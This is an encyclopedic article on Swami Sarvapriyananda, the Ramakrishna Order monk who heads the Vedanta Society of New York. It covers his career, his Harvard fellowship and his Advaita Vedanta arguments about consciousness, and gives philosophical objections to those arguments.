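# Swami Sarvapriyananda: Ramakrishna Order monk and head of the Vedanta Society of New York

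## Early life, entry into the Ramakrishna Order and teaching posts in India, 1971 to 2015

Swami Sarvapriyananda (born Biswarup Mitra, 10 February 1971) is a Hindu monk who leads the Vedanta Society of New York, a centre of the Ramakrishna Order. He teaches Advaita Vedanta, the non-dual school of Hindu philosophy, and his recorded lectures have a worldwide online following. The society's *Media Kit* lists his long public conversations with David Chalmers and Bernardo Kastrup, philosophers who work on consciousness. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, invited him and other religious thinkers to its San Francisco headquarters to discuss ethics. Earlier, he spent about twenty-one years in the Order in India, first as a novice and later running schools and teaching novices.

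### The Order and its two bodies

The Ramakrishna Order takes its name from Ramakrishna (1836–1886), a Bengali saint. In January 1886, a few months before his death, he gave the ochre cloth of renunciation to twelve young disciples. That autumn they set up a monastery in a dilapidated house at Baranagar, near Kolkata. Their leader, Swami Vivekananda (1863–1902), lectured in the United States from 1893, started the Vedanta Society of New York in 1894, and organized the Order as an institution after he returned to India. The Order's headquarters is at Belur Math, also near Kolkata.

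The Order works through two organisations, the Ramakrishna Math and the Ramakrishna Mission. Ramakrishna Math's *Ramakrishna Order* describes the Math as a monastic organisation for men ("math" means "monastery"). The Mission is a registered society in which those monks and lay devotees run social services, mainly in India. The two are legally and financially separate but share a headquarters. A man joins the Math, and the Order may then post him to a school or hospital that belongs to the Mission. Women join a parallel body, the Sri Sarada Math.

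Education is a large part of the Order's work. In April 2024 the Math and Mission had 279 branch centres, 68 of them outside India, and ran 748 educational institutions with more than 200,000 students. According to Belur Math's *FAQs on Joining the Ramakrishna Order*, applicants must be graduates, partly because monks have to manage schools, colleges and hospitals and partly because universities and international forums invite them to speak. Sarvapriyananda later did both kinds of work.

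### From novice to full monk

Accounts of Sarvapriyananda's life mention two ceremonies that mark a monk's progress. The first is mantra initiation, in which a guru gives the aspirant a sacred name of God and teaches him to repeat it and to meditate. Lay devotees also receive this initiation, and it does not make anyone a monk. In the Ramakrishna Order, only the President, the Vice-Presidents and a few other selected monks may give it. The second is sannyasa, the final vows of renunciation.

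A novice normally waits at least nine years between joining the Order and taking sannyasa, the final vows. Belur Math's *Probationers’ Training Centre* describes the first five years. A newcomer spends a year as a pre-probationer, after which the head of his centre judges his conduct and fitness for monastic life. If approved, he serves two years as a probationer and can then enter the seminary at Belur Math for a two-year residential course. Sannyasa normally follows at least four years after the course ends. A novice wears white. At sannyasa he changes to ochre, takes the title "swami" and receives a new name ending in "-ananda", from the Sanskrit for bliss.

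The rules described here are the Order's current ones and may have been somewhat different in the 1990s. Applicants with a postgraduate degree can join up to the age of 30. Monks draw no salary, own no property and do not choose where they live. After about three years at most in the centre where he joined, a novice must be ready to go wherever the senior monks at Belur Math send him. A monk's posts therefore reflect what his superiors wanted from him, and only indirectly his own preferences.

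### What Advaita Vedanta claims

Vedanta is the family of Hindu philosophies based on the Upanishads, Sanskrit texts the oldest of which date from before 700 BCE. Its schools disagree about how the individual self is related to God. Dualist schools hold that the two remain distinct forever. Advaita, which means "not two", holds that the true self (atman) and the ultimate reality (Brahman) have always been one pure consciousness.

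Advaitins use "self" to mean awareness, not the person with a name, a career and a temper. The body changes, thoughts and moods come and go, and a person is aware of all of them. Advaitins treat everything that appears to this awareness, including thoughts, as something other than the self. They also make a much larger claim, that this awareness is the same in everyone and is the sole reality, of which the world is an appearance.

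The traditional illustration is a rope that someone mistakes for a snake in poor light. The snake disappears when the person sees the rope properly, though the rope itself hasn't changed. In Advaita, liberation is likewise the recognition of something that was true all along. A reader can partly test the move from thoughts to the awareness of thoughts by introspection. The move from one person's awareness to the reality behind everything is far harder to check, and other Vedantins reject it.

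My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Vedanta Talks* includes notes on a lecture in which Sarvapriyananda compares three ways to peace of mind. A practitioner of yoga stills the mind through meditation, and a devotee surrenders to God's will. The Vedantic philosopher recognises that his real nature is awareness, which was never attached (*asanga* in Sanskrit) to the events of his life. Sarvapriyananda gives several arguments for this last view. The Ramakrishna Order asks its monks to combine philosophical inquiry with meditation, devotion and unselfish work, so a monk who specialises in Advaita is still expected to practise the other three.

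The doctrine also applies to the Order's schools and hospitals. If the self of every person is Brahman, then serving a pupil or a patient is serving God, and the Order counts this service as a form of worship. Vivekananda gave the Order a Sanskrit motto that names both one's own liberation and the welfare of the world as its aims.

### Bhubaneswar and business school

Biswarup Mitra was born in Kolkata but grew up in Bhubaneswar, the capital of the eastern state of Odisha. His father was an officer of the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service. His parents and grandparents had taken initiation in the Ramakrishna Order's tradition, and he has said that Ramakrishna and Vivekananda attracted him from childhood.

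His best-known account of those years comes from an interview with Emily Farnsworth, published in Harvard Divinity School's *Being. On Campus* (2019). He told her that at school in Bhubaneswar he wrote down his two ambitions in life: "Number one, be a pilot, and number two, find God." As he grew older the two changed places, "until only number one remained". He called himself a bookworm and traced his early interest in spiritual life to growing up in a house that had no cable television or internet but did have his parents' books on Vivekananda and on the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture in which Krishna instructs the warrior Arjuna.

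He recalled this story in middle age, and it is polished enough to suggest that he had told it before. Harvard Gazette's *Hindu monastics at Harvard* (2019) is a lightly edited version of the same interview, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. The story is still plausible, since children of initiated families grow up with such books and the Order's advice to would-be monks begins with a reading list on Ramakrishna and Vivekananda.

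Before entering the monastery, Sarvapriyananda took a postgraduate degree in management at the Xavier Institute of Management in Bhubaneswar (XIMB). The best evidence for this comes from outside the Order, in a December 2020 OdishaBytes column by Chandra Shekhar Chitrala, a vice president of the institute's alumni association. The column, "Life After MBA", is about graduates who left the usual business career, and it places Sarvapriyananda in the batch of 1994.

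He joined the Order the same year, at about 23, with no corporate career in between. The timing fits the Order's advice, as Belur Math urges students who feel drawn to monastic life to finish their course first and warns them not to let their studies become "the first casualty" of renunciation.

### Initiation in 1994, final vows in 2004

Mitra received mantra initiation in 1994 from Swami Bhuteshananda (1901–1998), the twelfth President of the Order. Bhuteshananda's guru was Swami Saradananda, a direct disciple of Ramakrishna who had also worked at the New York society in the 1890s. Lineage matters in this tradition, and only two teachers stand between Ramakrishna and Sarvapriyananda.

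Ten years later, in 2004, he took sannyasa from Swami Ranganathananda, who had succeeded Bhuteshananda as President, and became Swami Sarvapriyananda. The Order now requires a wait of at least nine years.

The dates have better support than the names of the gurus. Vedanta Society of New York's *Resident Minister* gives 1994 for his entry and 2004 for his vows. Farnsworth described him in October 2019 as a monk of over 25 years, which lends some support to the 1994 date, though she probably got that figure from him. Neither the Society's biography nor her article names either guru. Both names are plausible, since the Order's most senior monks give initiation and Bhuteshananda was its president from 1989 until his death in 1998.

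The Society's biography leaves out his earlier name. It appears as "Biswarup Mitra" in *Swami Sarvapriyananda*, a contributor page on the website of Closer To Truth, an interview series on science and philosophy. The rest of that page follows the Society's biography almost word for word, so its compiler was probably collecting existing text and not doing new research.

### Posts in India

The record of his work in India consists almost entirely of the Order's own biographies. The version now on the New York society's website names one post, acharya (teacher) at the novices' training centre, and covers the rest with the phrase "various capacities in different educational institutes". Chitrala's column lists three more posts. His sentence about the training centre is nearly identical to the Society's, so he evidently worked from a biography that the Order had circulated, and his column is not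 independent evidence. Nobody has much reason to invent a vice-principalship, and former colleagues could easily contradict a false claim. But the list has no dates and may not be in chronological order.

Sarvapriyananda's first listed teaching post was vice principal of Deoghar Vidyapith, a higher secondary school that the Ramakrishna Mission runs in Deoghar, in what is now Jharkhand. Monks of the Order commonly serve at such schools. Swami Tathagatananda, his predecessor as minister in New York, had been an assistant at the same school decades earlier.

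He was also principal of the Ramakrishna Mission Shikshanamandira, a teacher-training college at Belur Math.

Only the third post can be dated. Chitrala calls him the first registrar of "the Vivekananda University at Belur Math". The location identifies it as the Ramakrishna Mission Vivekananda University, now called the Ramakrishna Mission Vivekananda Educational and Research Institute. The Indian government has given it "deemed" university status, which allows it to award its own degrees. According to Belur Math's *Ramakrishna Mission Vivekananda University Belur*, it formally opened on 4 July 2005. If he was its first registrar, he presumably took up the post around that time, about a year after his final vows.

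The registrar of an Indian university is its chief administrative officer and oversees records, admissions and examinations. The first registrar also has to set up those systems. The new university's main fields are unusually varied and include special education and disability management, rural and tribal development, and India's spiritual and cultural heritage. Its main campus is at Belur, and it now also teaches at Mission centres in Coimbatore, Narendrapur and Ranchi. A management graduate was an obvious candidate for the job, although that is a guess about his superiors' reasoning. The claim that he was the first registrar comes only from the Order's biographical material.

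His last post in India was as an acharya, or teacher, at the Probationers' Training Centre at Belur Math, the seminary where every novice of the Order spends two years. He must have taken the course himself a decade or so earlier, probably in the late 1990s if the timetable was the same then. The syllabus covers Vedanta and the Hindu scriptures, Sanskrit, English, yoga philosophy, Indian psychology, Western philosophy, comparative religion and the lives of saints from several traditions. Outside the classroom, the novices practise contemplation, ritual worship and yoga postures, and do gardening and service work.

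Teaching there differs from university teaching. Belur Math tells its novices to study scripture for firm conviction and, in the end, for direct realisation of what the texts teach, and it plays down scholarship for its own sake. An acharya has to know the arguments well enough to answer a sceptical graduate, even though everyone in the room has already committed his life to the conclusion. The syllabus also required the centre's teachers, between them, to teach both Indian and Western philosophy. Sarvapriyananda later drew on both in his public conversations about consciousness.

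He stayed in touch with the training centre's staff after he left. In 2019, while he was studying at Harvard, he told Farnsworth that the acharyas in India wanted to hear about the teaching methods there and how the students responded to the material. Belur Math decides which monks serve abroad, and candidates cannot count on such a posting when they join. The Order sent him to its temple in Hollywood at the end of 2015.

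## Minister in Hollywood and New York, with the Harvard year and interfaith work, from 2015

### Thirteen months in Hollywood

Sarvapriyananda started work as assistant minister of the Vedanta Society of Southern California on 3 December 2015. American Vedanta societies call the monk who leads them the "minister". According to his biography on the podcast host Omny.fm, he taught regular evening classes at the Hollywood temple, gave Sunday talks at each of the society's centres and led monthly retreats at Vivekananda House, the South Pasadena house where Vivekananda stayed in 1900. He also helped Swami Sarvadevananda with the major pujas, or worship ceremonies.

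After teaching young men who had joined the Order at Belur Math, he taught lay people in California and travelled to give retreats at other centres around the country. Some of his audiences had no connection with Vedanta. On 11 September 2016, the anniversary of Vivekananda's first speech in Chicago, he lectured at North Dakota State University in Fargo. The organisers advertised his subject as universal harmony, in answer to "violence, intolerance and bigotry".

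### The New York post

Swami Tathagatananda, minister of the Vedanta Society of New York since 1977, died on 25 June 2016, and Sarvapriyananda succeeded him about six months later. Omny.fm gives 5 January 2017 as the date he took up his duties, while the 2018 Global Bhagavad Gita Convention's profile of him gives 6 January. The society gives only the month.

The Vedanta Society of New York began in 1894 in two rented rooms on West 33rd Street, after American students asked Vivekananda for a permanent centre. It has been at 34 West 71st Street in Manhattan since 1921. The society lists only three heads between 1912 and 2016: Swamis Bodhananda, Pavitrananda and Tathagatananda. Each served until he died. The Order can move a monk whenever it chooses, but it has tended to keep its New York ministers in place.

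### A minister's week

Much of the weekly timetable predates Sarvapriyananda's tenure. Pavitrananda, who arrived in 1951, lectured on Sundays and taught a general class with questions on Tuesday nights. Sarvapriyananda also lectures on Sundays and teaches on Tuesdays and Fridays. His Tuesday class, at 7:30 p.m., has been on the *Gospel of Sri Ramakrishna*, a disciple's record of Ramakrishna's conversations.

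The Vedanta Society of New York also holds a vesper service every evening at 6:30, with devotional songs followed by silent meditation. Sarvapriyananda performs the special worship on the birthdays of Ramakrishna, his wife Sarada Devi and Vivekananda, and at Durga Puja, the autumn festival of the goddess Durga. Regular attenders who live in New York, New Jersey or Connecticut can apply for membership, which he must approve. Lectures and classes stop for the summer and resume in September.

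According to the Vedanta Society of New York's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Swami Sarvapriyananda does not give mantra initiation, and his schedule leaves no time for private interviews. Not giving initiation fits the Order's rule on who may initiate, but the lack of interviews is more surprising in a tradition that depends so much on the bond between teacher and pupil. Someone who discovers him online and wants a personal guru has to look elsewhere, and the society refers enquirers to other Vedanta centres.

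The clearest change since his arrival is in how people attend the Sunday service. The Vedanta Society of New York's *Activities* (2012) describes the service as a meditation followed by an hour's lecture at eleven o'clock, and doesn't mention booking or a broadcast. By 2025 the society was streaming the lecture live on YouTube and opening registration for seats at seven on Thursday evening. The society calls itself a small centre with limited space, so his online following probably made registration necessary, though the pandemic may also have contributed.

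### A student again at Harvard

In the autumn of 2019, less than three years into the New York job, he began a year of study at Harvard Divinity School as a Nagral Fellow while keeping his post. He was one of the first three Hindu monastics in the programme, which Vibhu and Ajit Nagral funded. The School modelled it on its Buddhist Ministry Initiative, which had been bringing monks from Asia for a year of study since 2012. The Harvard Gazette reported on 1 November 2019 that the programme was meant to enrich the School and send the monastics home with a broader outlook.

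The other two fellows were Brahmacharini Shweta Chaitanya and Sadhak Akshar. Chaitanya, a monastic in training, taught in Houston for the Chinmaya Mission, which also follows Advaita. Akshar belonged to BAPS Swaminarayan Sanstha, a devotional movement with roots in Gujarat. His school of Vedanta recognises five distinct realities, whereas Advaita recognises one, so he differed from the other fellows on a fundamental question.

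All three took "Introduction to the Upanishads" with Francis X. Clooney, a Jesuit and professor of comparative theology. They recited the texts in Sanskrit and gave presentations on how their own traditions study them. Sarvapriyananda also took courses on the New Testament and the philosophy of mind. He later said that in almost every philosophy of mind class he wanted to announce that he could solve the problem, but restrained himself.

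The programme survived the pandemic. In Harvard Divinity School's *Examining Faith through a Different Lens* (2022), Clooney describes a "difficult gap year" in 2020–21, after which two more monastics arrived. The school's *Hindu Monastics Program* counts nine monastics so far, including Brahmacharini Durga of the Ramakrishna Order, who came in 2024–25.

### The panel of March 2020

The three fellows spoke together on 11 March 2020. Because of the coronavirus, the room was nearly empty and most of the audience watched online. The transcript, Harvard Divinity School's *Vedanta for the 21st Century* (2020), records in detail how Sarvapriyananda presents Advaita to academics and answers criticism. Clooney introduced him as "an absolute superstar" and said that half the people he met on campus seemed to have seen him online already.

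Sarvapriyananda began by separating Advaita from two kinds of religion. In the first, people believe in God on the authority of scripture and teachers. He thought this approach vulnerable to sceptics such as Richard Dawkins and Christopher Hitchens, though he recommended both men to anyone inclined to fanaticism. In the second, mystics say they have experienced God directly. A neuroscientist can reply that a brain tumour caused the experience, and most people never have such an experience. Advaita, he argued, relies only on experiences everyone already has: waking, dreaming and deep sleep, and awareness of one's own body and thoughts. By reasoning about what in these experiences is the seer and what is seen, the student comes to know that his or her own reality is the absolute.

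He admitted that he was drawing the lines too strictly, since Advaita has room for both faith and mystical experience. He also said that reasoning takes the student only to the edge, after which "an intuitive jump" has to occur. This is a large concession, because a sceptic can accept everything he says about waking and sleep and still decline to jump. The sceptic can also ask whether the intuition reveals anything beyond the state of a brain, as Sarvapriyananda had just asked about the mystic's vision.

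After a few minutes on consciousness, he turned to what he called a "grand unified theory of religion", based on a sentence from the Upanishads, *tat tvam asi*, or "that thou art". Religions such as Christianity, Islam and devotional Hinduism look for "that", meaning God, and have to struggle with whether God exists. Others, such as Buddhism and Jainism, start from "thou", the seeker. People don't doubt their own existence, but they find it surrounded by suffering. Advaita holds that "that" and "thou" are identical, so the existence the seeker is certain of is infinite. Buddhists may find this scheme too neat, since most of them deny that there is any permanent self to identify with God.

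One listener asked how a path of knowledge fits with Ramakrishna's teaching that people see God only through God's grace. Sarvapriyananda replied that grace is central to devotional religion and has a different meaning in Advaita. The Upanishads teach that the self reveals itself to the person it chooses. Shankara, the philosopher whose commentaries are the classical statement of Advaita, explained that it chooses whoever chooses it. "If you really want it, you're going to get it," Sarvapriyananda said. On this reading, grace is close to the seeker's own determination.

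The most searching criticism came from Anantanand Rambachan, a professor of religion at St. Olaf College in Minnesota and himself an Advaitin. He warned that a school which claims the highest knowledge can become arrogant and see no need to learn from others, though he exempted that evening's speakers. He also pointed out that renunciants wrote the main commentaries. They read the texts for teachings on personal liberation, so they did not ask what the texts implied about family, community or injustice.

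Clooney raised the point about renunciation with Sarvapriyananda, who agreed that the commentaries keep returning to the monk's perspective. He thought Vivekananda had already corrected this in the late nineteenth century by telling people to see God in every person and situation and by taking Vedanta from the forests into the cities. He added that neither Krishna nor Arjuna was a renunciant.

A community organiser in the audience then asked why the monastic orders had not fought harder against caste and the segregation of women. Sarvapriyananda answered with an example from his New Testament class, which was discussing how Christians had used the Bible both to defend and to oppose slavery. Religions tend to side with the conservative part of society, he said, but their texts also contain resources for changing it. He had said the same to Suraj Yengde, a scholar and activist at Harvard's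 Kennedy School. Yengde is a Dalit, a member of the castes that other Hindus long treated as untouchable. Sarvapriyananda told him that the Gita and the Upanishads belong to Dalits too, and that Dalits can reject the texts or insist on a better reading.

His point about scripture is fair, but the question was about the conduct of monastic orders, and he said little about that. His answer also leaves much of the reinterpretation to the people harmed by the old readings. But a few minutes later, Chaitanya said that marginalised people were already discussing these things, and that the harder discussion had to take place among the privileged and lead to practical results, such as monasteries where women can find a room and people of any caste can study.

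### Yoga, management and human rights

He usually speaks more simply outside the universities. For the International Day of Yoga in June 2018, TIME (2018) asked several Indian teachers what yoga is for. Sarvapriyananda regretted "some vulgarization and distortion of yoga today", which he blamed on commercial motives, and welcomed the Indian government's moves towards common standards. But he also said that yoga is thriving because people worldwide have taken it up, and that they should be free to innovate. He did not say who should decide when innovation becomes distortion.

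Sarvapriyananda believes that much of yoga lies outside the physical exercises and helps people discover what they are beyond their bodies. This view has a precedent in Vivekananda's *Raja Yoga*, which the New York society published in the 1890s. The book is based on the Yoga Sutras, a classical text largely about training the mind.

He uses the Bhagavad Gita to connect his religious work with his management degree. He spoke on this subject in 2016 at Seton Hall University in New Jersey, a Catholic university that requires all its first-year students to study the Gita. He spoke on the Gita again on 14 August 2020, at an online forum that the university held with a Singapore committee. His abstract in Seton Hall University's *Gita 2020 Conference Program* (2020) begins with the familiar question of why people fail to do what they know to be good and do what they know to be bad.

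Arjuna asks Krishna a version of this question in the third chapter of the Gita (verse 36). Krishna answers that desire and anger drive people to act against their better judgement. Desire works through the senses, the mind and the intellect, so Arjuna should first control his senses and then steady himself by knowing the self, which is higher than the intellect. Sarvapriyananda called this a "profound soteriology" (an account of salvation) and thought it would also interest psychologists and human resources specialists. They would probably find the advice about self-control easier to use than the rest, but Krishna's full remedy, and the reason the Gita gives for self-control, depend on a self beyond the intellect.

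He was more of a preacher at the Vivekananda Festival in London on 21 July 2019, where the Vivekananda Human Centre celebrated its twenty-fifth anniversary. According to bdnews24's *Vivekananda Festival held in London with great fervour* (2019), he told younger listeners to have faith in themselves, a definite aim and the power to concentrate. He also predicted that Vivekananda's thought would become the ideology of the modern world, because it combines service with spirituality and grounds religion in reason. The audience had come to honour Vivekananda and was unlikely to dispute this, but the prediction is hard to reconcile with the fact that most religious people belong to traditions he did not shape.

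The society also lists talks he gave at the United Nations headquarters and at the 2018 Parliament of the World's Religions in Toronto, the modern successor to the 1893 meeting that made Vivekananda famous. The Toronto gathering ran from 1 to 7 November, according to the Berkley Center's *Technocracy, Ecological Crisis, and the Parliament of the World's Religions*, and its theme was inclusion and love. The society's biography doesn't give the subject of either talk.

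The UN's human rights office in Geneva chose him as keynote speaker for a closed meeting on 25 August 2025. OHCHR's concept note, *Diversity as Strength* (2025), allotted thirty minutes to his address and fifty to discussion with invited diplomats, academics and civil society groups. The organisers hoped that Vedanta could help human rights appeal to people who find the legal language foreign. They reasoned that all beings are one and divine, so differences of creed, gender or race express this unity rather than threaten it. Rambachan's criticism at Harvard also applies to this argument. Hindu teachers proclaimed the oneness of all beings for centuries while living comfortably with caste, so believing in it has not been enough to make people treat each other as equals.

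## The online lectures and books: his audience and his arguments

Most people who know Sarvapriyananda's teaching know it from recordings. The Vedanta Society of New York opened its YouTube channel on 23 September 2010, more than six years before he arrived. On 17 April 2025 the channel had 346,000 subscribers and 923 videos, according to vidIQ's *Vedanta Society of New York Statistiques de la chaîne YouTube* (2025).

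Playboard's *Vedanta Society of New York YouTube Channel Analytics Report*, which is undated but evidently earlier, lists 307,000 subscribers, 860 videos and 39.2 million views, or about 45,600 views per video. Playboard's own average is lower, at 6.9% of the subscriber count, or roughly 21,000 views. That average probably covers only recent uploads, which would mean that older talks account for much of the channel's views.

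The channel belongs to the society, so these totals measure his following only approximately. The computer scientist Mandikal (2024) provides a better measure of Sarvapriyananda's own output in *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools*, having collected 612 of his YouTube talks, totaling 765 hours and averaging an hour and a quarter each. About 97% of the material is in English and 3% in Sanskrit. Mandikal used the transcripts to test whether a language model answers questions about Advaita better when it can look up relevant passages. Evaluators preferred the version with the lookup 81% of the time, and the Vedanta specialists among them said they would likely use such a tool in their daily study.

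The society also releases his talks as podcasts, and the meditation app Waking Up lists him among its teachers. There are no reliable listener figures for either and no reliable dated ranking of his most-watched talks.

### Guest appearances and weekly classes

The early growth of this audience is hard to date. Closer To Truth mentions talks at TEDx, Google and the Science and Nonduality conference, which brings together scientists and spiritual teachers, but doesn't say where or when he gave them. Buddha at the Gas Pump's *445. Swami Sarvapriyananda* (2018) dates the recording of his two-hour conversation with Rick Archer to 3 March 2018. Archer interviews people he describes as spiritually awakening, so many of his listeners already knew words like "Advaita".

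In their second interview, Buddha at the Gas Pump's *Enlightenment, AI, and Advaita Vedanta*, Archer said he had taken Sarvapriyananda's Zoom classes for most of the nearly eight years since the first. Other hosts brought him listeners from outside Vedanta circles. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and critic of religion, interviewed him in February 2023, and so has Alex O'Connor, a British podcaster known for debating religious believers. Sarvapriyananda has also held public conversations with the author Deepak Chopra and with Rupert Spira, an English teacher of non-duality.

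In New York he regularly teaches courses, gives Sunday lectures and answers questions in "Ask Swami" sessions. In the courses, he goes through a text verse by verse and explains the Sanskrit. He has taught the Bhagavad Gita, six of the Upanishads and several later manuals of Advaita, including *Aparokshanubhuti* and *Vedantasara*. Each Sunday lecture is on a theme, and listeners don't need to have followed a course. The society publishes each "Ask Swami" recording with a list of the questions, so viewers can skip to one they share. It was still holding these sessions in April 2026.

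### C + O = E

In *The Mirror of Consciousness*, a talk at the Hollywood temple, Sarvapriyananda describes showing a thick introduction to logic to a fellow monk, a pure mathematician. The monk read the list of formulas at the back for a couple of minutes, then asked why the author had been so verbose. Sarvapriyananda tells the story because he thinks Advaita can also be stated in very few words.

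He offered his own formula at South Park Commons, a San Francisco community and venture fund for people deciding what to work on next. The society released the recording on 4 May 2026 as *The Equation of Consciousness & The True Self*. The formula is C + O = E, meaning that consciousness plus an object gives experience. When someone hears a bell, for example, the sound is the object. When it stops, another object takes its place, but the person is still conscious.

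The Hollywood talk gives the reasoning more fully. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Every experience consists of consciousness and an object.
2. Whatever a person is aware of is an object, and is therefore different from the awareness of it.
3. People are aware of their bodies, and also of their thoughts, emotions and personalities.
4. So a person is none of these things, and is the awareness to which they all appear.

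Philosophers call awareness in this sense witness consciousness. At South Park Commons, Sarvapriyananda concluded that it is single, continuous and unchanging, that it is the "light of lights" by which people know everything else, including their own minds, and that it is the true self.

The method is old. One manual he teaches is *Drg Drishya Viveka*, "telling the seer from the seen". In its first verse, the eye sees forms, the mind observes the eye, and the witness observes the mind, but nothing observes the witness. *Awakening as a Trait-Level Transformation of Consciousness* (2026) calls this a progressive discrimination between awareness and what it observes.

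The argument depends mostly on its second step. When a man looks at his own eye in a mirror, the thing that sees is also the thing seen. An Advaitin will answer that he sees only an organ, and that his awareness of it never appears in the mirror. That is true, and it shows that people don't find awareness among the objects they are aware of. But awareness could still be something the body does, like digestion, rather than one of its parts.

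Sarvapriyananda's equation also relies on the unstated assumption that consciousness stays the same from one experience to the next. When a person hears a bell and then smells coffee, the equation gives C + O₁ = E₁ and C + O₂ = E₂, with the same C in both. A critic could write C₁ and C₂ instead, and each line would still describe the experience correctly. The claim that consciousness is continuous and unchanging therefore needs separate support. Advaitins look for it in memory and in sleep. The person who smells the coffee remembers hearing the bell, and in the Hollywood talk Sarvapriyananda says that one consciousness illumines waking, dream and deep sleep.

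### From a witness to one consciousness

A listener who accepted all of this would believe that the witness and the world are two different things. Sarvapriyananda tells his audiences that this is only a teaching stage. He then teaches, in a paradox he often repeats, that a person is different from everything he or she is aware of, yet none of those things is different from the person.

He explains it with an image from a hymn by Shankara that compares the universe to a city seen in a mirror. He asks the audience to forget the real Los Angeles outside and look only at the reflection. Wherever there is a street or a car in the reflected city, there is mirror. An earthquake in that city would not crack the glass. Someone could count the buildings and the people but would find nothing there besides the mirror. In the same way, he says, consciousness is the ground of the universe, nothing that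 happens in the universe damages it, and nothing exists besides it.

This doesn't make the world vanish. Credit cards still work and food still has its taste. In Buddha at the Gas Pump's *Swami Sarvapriyananda Transcript*, he compares it to learning that the sky contains no blue substance and still enjoying the blue. He also quotes Vivekananda's statement "God only is; the all is not," which corrected a disciple who thought he had taught that all is God.

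Sarvapriyananda calls the claim about the universe "huge" and admits that he is illustrating it with examples. He tells the audience that he is slipping words in and that they should catch him doing it, and he points to "experienced" in the phrase "the experienced universe". The warning is fair, because everything anyone experiences is in experience by definition, while the dispute is about whether anything exists outside experience.

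Bill Conrad, a physicist and the senior member of the California society, pressed him on this. Conrad, who was turning 100 the year of the talk, proposed leaving a camera in a room while both men went out, so that the pictures would show the room had existed with nobody there to be conscious of it. Sarvapriyananda replied that Conrad had thought of the experiment, left the room, come back and looked at the pictures, all in consciousness, and asked him, "At which point did you step outside your consciousness?"

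His answer is clever, but it shows only that nobody can check on the room without being conscious at some point. Nobody has ever studied a dinosaur without living millions of years after it died, yet dinosaurs did not depend on palaeontologists. Sarvapriyananda adds that consciousness is different from knowledge, so things nobody knows about can also be appearances in it. A man who dreams of a car park may assume that a whole city lies beyond it, and on waking he finds that the unseen city was as much in his mind as the car park. The example supports Sarvapriyananda's view only if waking life resembles a dream in this respect, which Conrad disputed.

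The argument from C + O = E is also limited to one person's experience, so it shows at most that each person has a witness. Samkhya, another classical Indian school, separates consciousness from nature in much the same way but concludes that there are many witnesses, one for each being. A philosopher can therefore accept Sarvapriyananda's first argument and still reject non-duality.

Advaitins reply that people tell each other apart by their bodies, memories, locations and characters, all of which count as objects under the first argument. So, they say, pure awareness has no features by which anyone could count two of it. This is probably the best argument for getting from the witness to one consciousness, but it is incomplete. Failing to find a difference between two things does not show that they are one, and a Samkhya philosopher would say that there are many witnesses.

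Sarvapriyananda says that everyone is equally the one consciousness. He counts the individual self among the appearances, just as the "I" in a dream is one of the dream's figures. The dream comparison can mislead here, because a dream has only one dreamer and the other people in it presumably feel nothing. Taken literally, it suggests that one person is real and has made up the rest, which is not what he means.

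### The subtle body and reflected consciousness

If there is only one consciousness, it is puzzling that one person can't feel another's toothache. One of the two further doctrines Advaita uses to explain this is the subtle body, which consists of the mind, senses and vital functions. Advaita distinguishes it from both the physical body and pure consciousness. Sarvapriyananda tells his listeners that the subtle body isn't very esoteric, since everyone feels it when thinking, remembering, wanting or suffering.

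The other doctrine is reflected consciousness. Sunlight fills the space around the earth at night, but the sky looks dark except where the moon reflects the light. Sarvapriyananda told Archer that pure consciousness is likewise everywhere, but only a mind reflects it, and this reflection is what people ordinarily mean by being conscious. Each person has a separate mind and so a separate stream of experience. A rock exists in consciousness without being conscious, because it has no subtle body, and he applies the same test to AI.

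Teachers of Advaita also use a hand gesture to show how the self relates to these bodies. The index finger stands for the ego. It normally lies with the other three fingers, which stand for the physical body, the subtle body and a still deeper "causal" body. The teacher bends it away from them to touch the thumb, which stands for pure consciousness.

The doctrines solve the toothache problem but raise a similar question. Someone who asks why a brain should have experiences can now ask why a mind should reflect consciousness when a rock doesn't. The answer that a rock has no subtle body identifies the difference but doesn't explain how the reflection works.

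### Does the brain produce the witness?

A neuroscientist's most obvious objection is that consciousness depends on the brain, since anaesthetics stop it and injuries change it. In *The Watcher, the Knower, the Spirit Self* (2024), Sarvapriyananda answers that theories based on brain activity cannot account for the subjective side of consciousness. This is close to what David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes in a brain are accompanied by experience at all.

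Sarvapriyananda has discussed the subject with Chalmers. The Vedanta Society of New York describes their dialogue as covering consciousness, realism and the nature of subjective experience, but does not date it. In the 2018 interview with Archer, he explained more clearly how far he thinks Chalmers's work helps Advaita. Chalmers was then exploring panpsychism, which treats consciousness as a basic feature of the universe alongside space, time and matter. Sarvapriyananda welcomed this but said "it still is not nondualism" because, like Samkhya, it leaves consciousness and nature as two realities.

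He was right to be careful, because the hard problem is a gap in an explanation that several theories could fill. In Scientific American's *David Chalmers Thinks the Hard Problem Is Really Hard*, Chalmers said he would be happy if, in 50 or 100 years, there were some serious mathematical theories of consciousness that were at least consistent with the data. Chalmers was hoping for a science of consciousness, while Advaitins believe the main question was settled long ago.

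Others deny that there is such a gap, including the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who has written an essay with Sarvapriyananda. Rovelli argued in 2026 that the hard problem is not what people say it is. Noema's *There Is A Soul, But Not A Transcendent One* (2026) summarises his case as being that the puzzle is left over from a Western religious habit of treating soul and body as separate, when both are of the same substance. If Rovelli is right, Sarvapriyananda's reply to the neuroscientist starts from a gap that does not exist.

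The idea of reflected consciousness lets him accept the medical evidence. In his account, an anaesthetic or a stroke disturbs the mind that reflects consciousness but leaves pure consciousness unchanged, just as a cloud covering the moon leaves sunlight unchanged. This view fits every known fact about the brain, but it would fit almost any other facts equally well, so brain research can neither refute it nor give it much support.

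Conrad had a more practical complaint. When he told Sarvapriyananda that his memory was failing, Sarvapriyananda replied that Conrad was the awareness of the slowing mind and was not slowing down himself. "Fat lot of good that does, Swami," Conrad said. Sarvapriyananda insists that it does help to step back from the mind and watch it as one watches a film. That may well be good advice, but a person can get this relief without settling whether the watcher would survive the loss of the brain.

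### The Buddhist objection

Buddhists accept much of the first argument. They too examine the body, feelings and thoughts and find no self in them. But most Buddhist schools also deny a permanent self behind these things, and many regard consciousness as a series of brief events, each giving rise to the next. On that view, the series is real, but people mistake it for a single lasting witness. This objection is a form of the C₁ and C₂ problem that is about two thousand years old.

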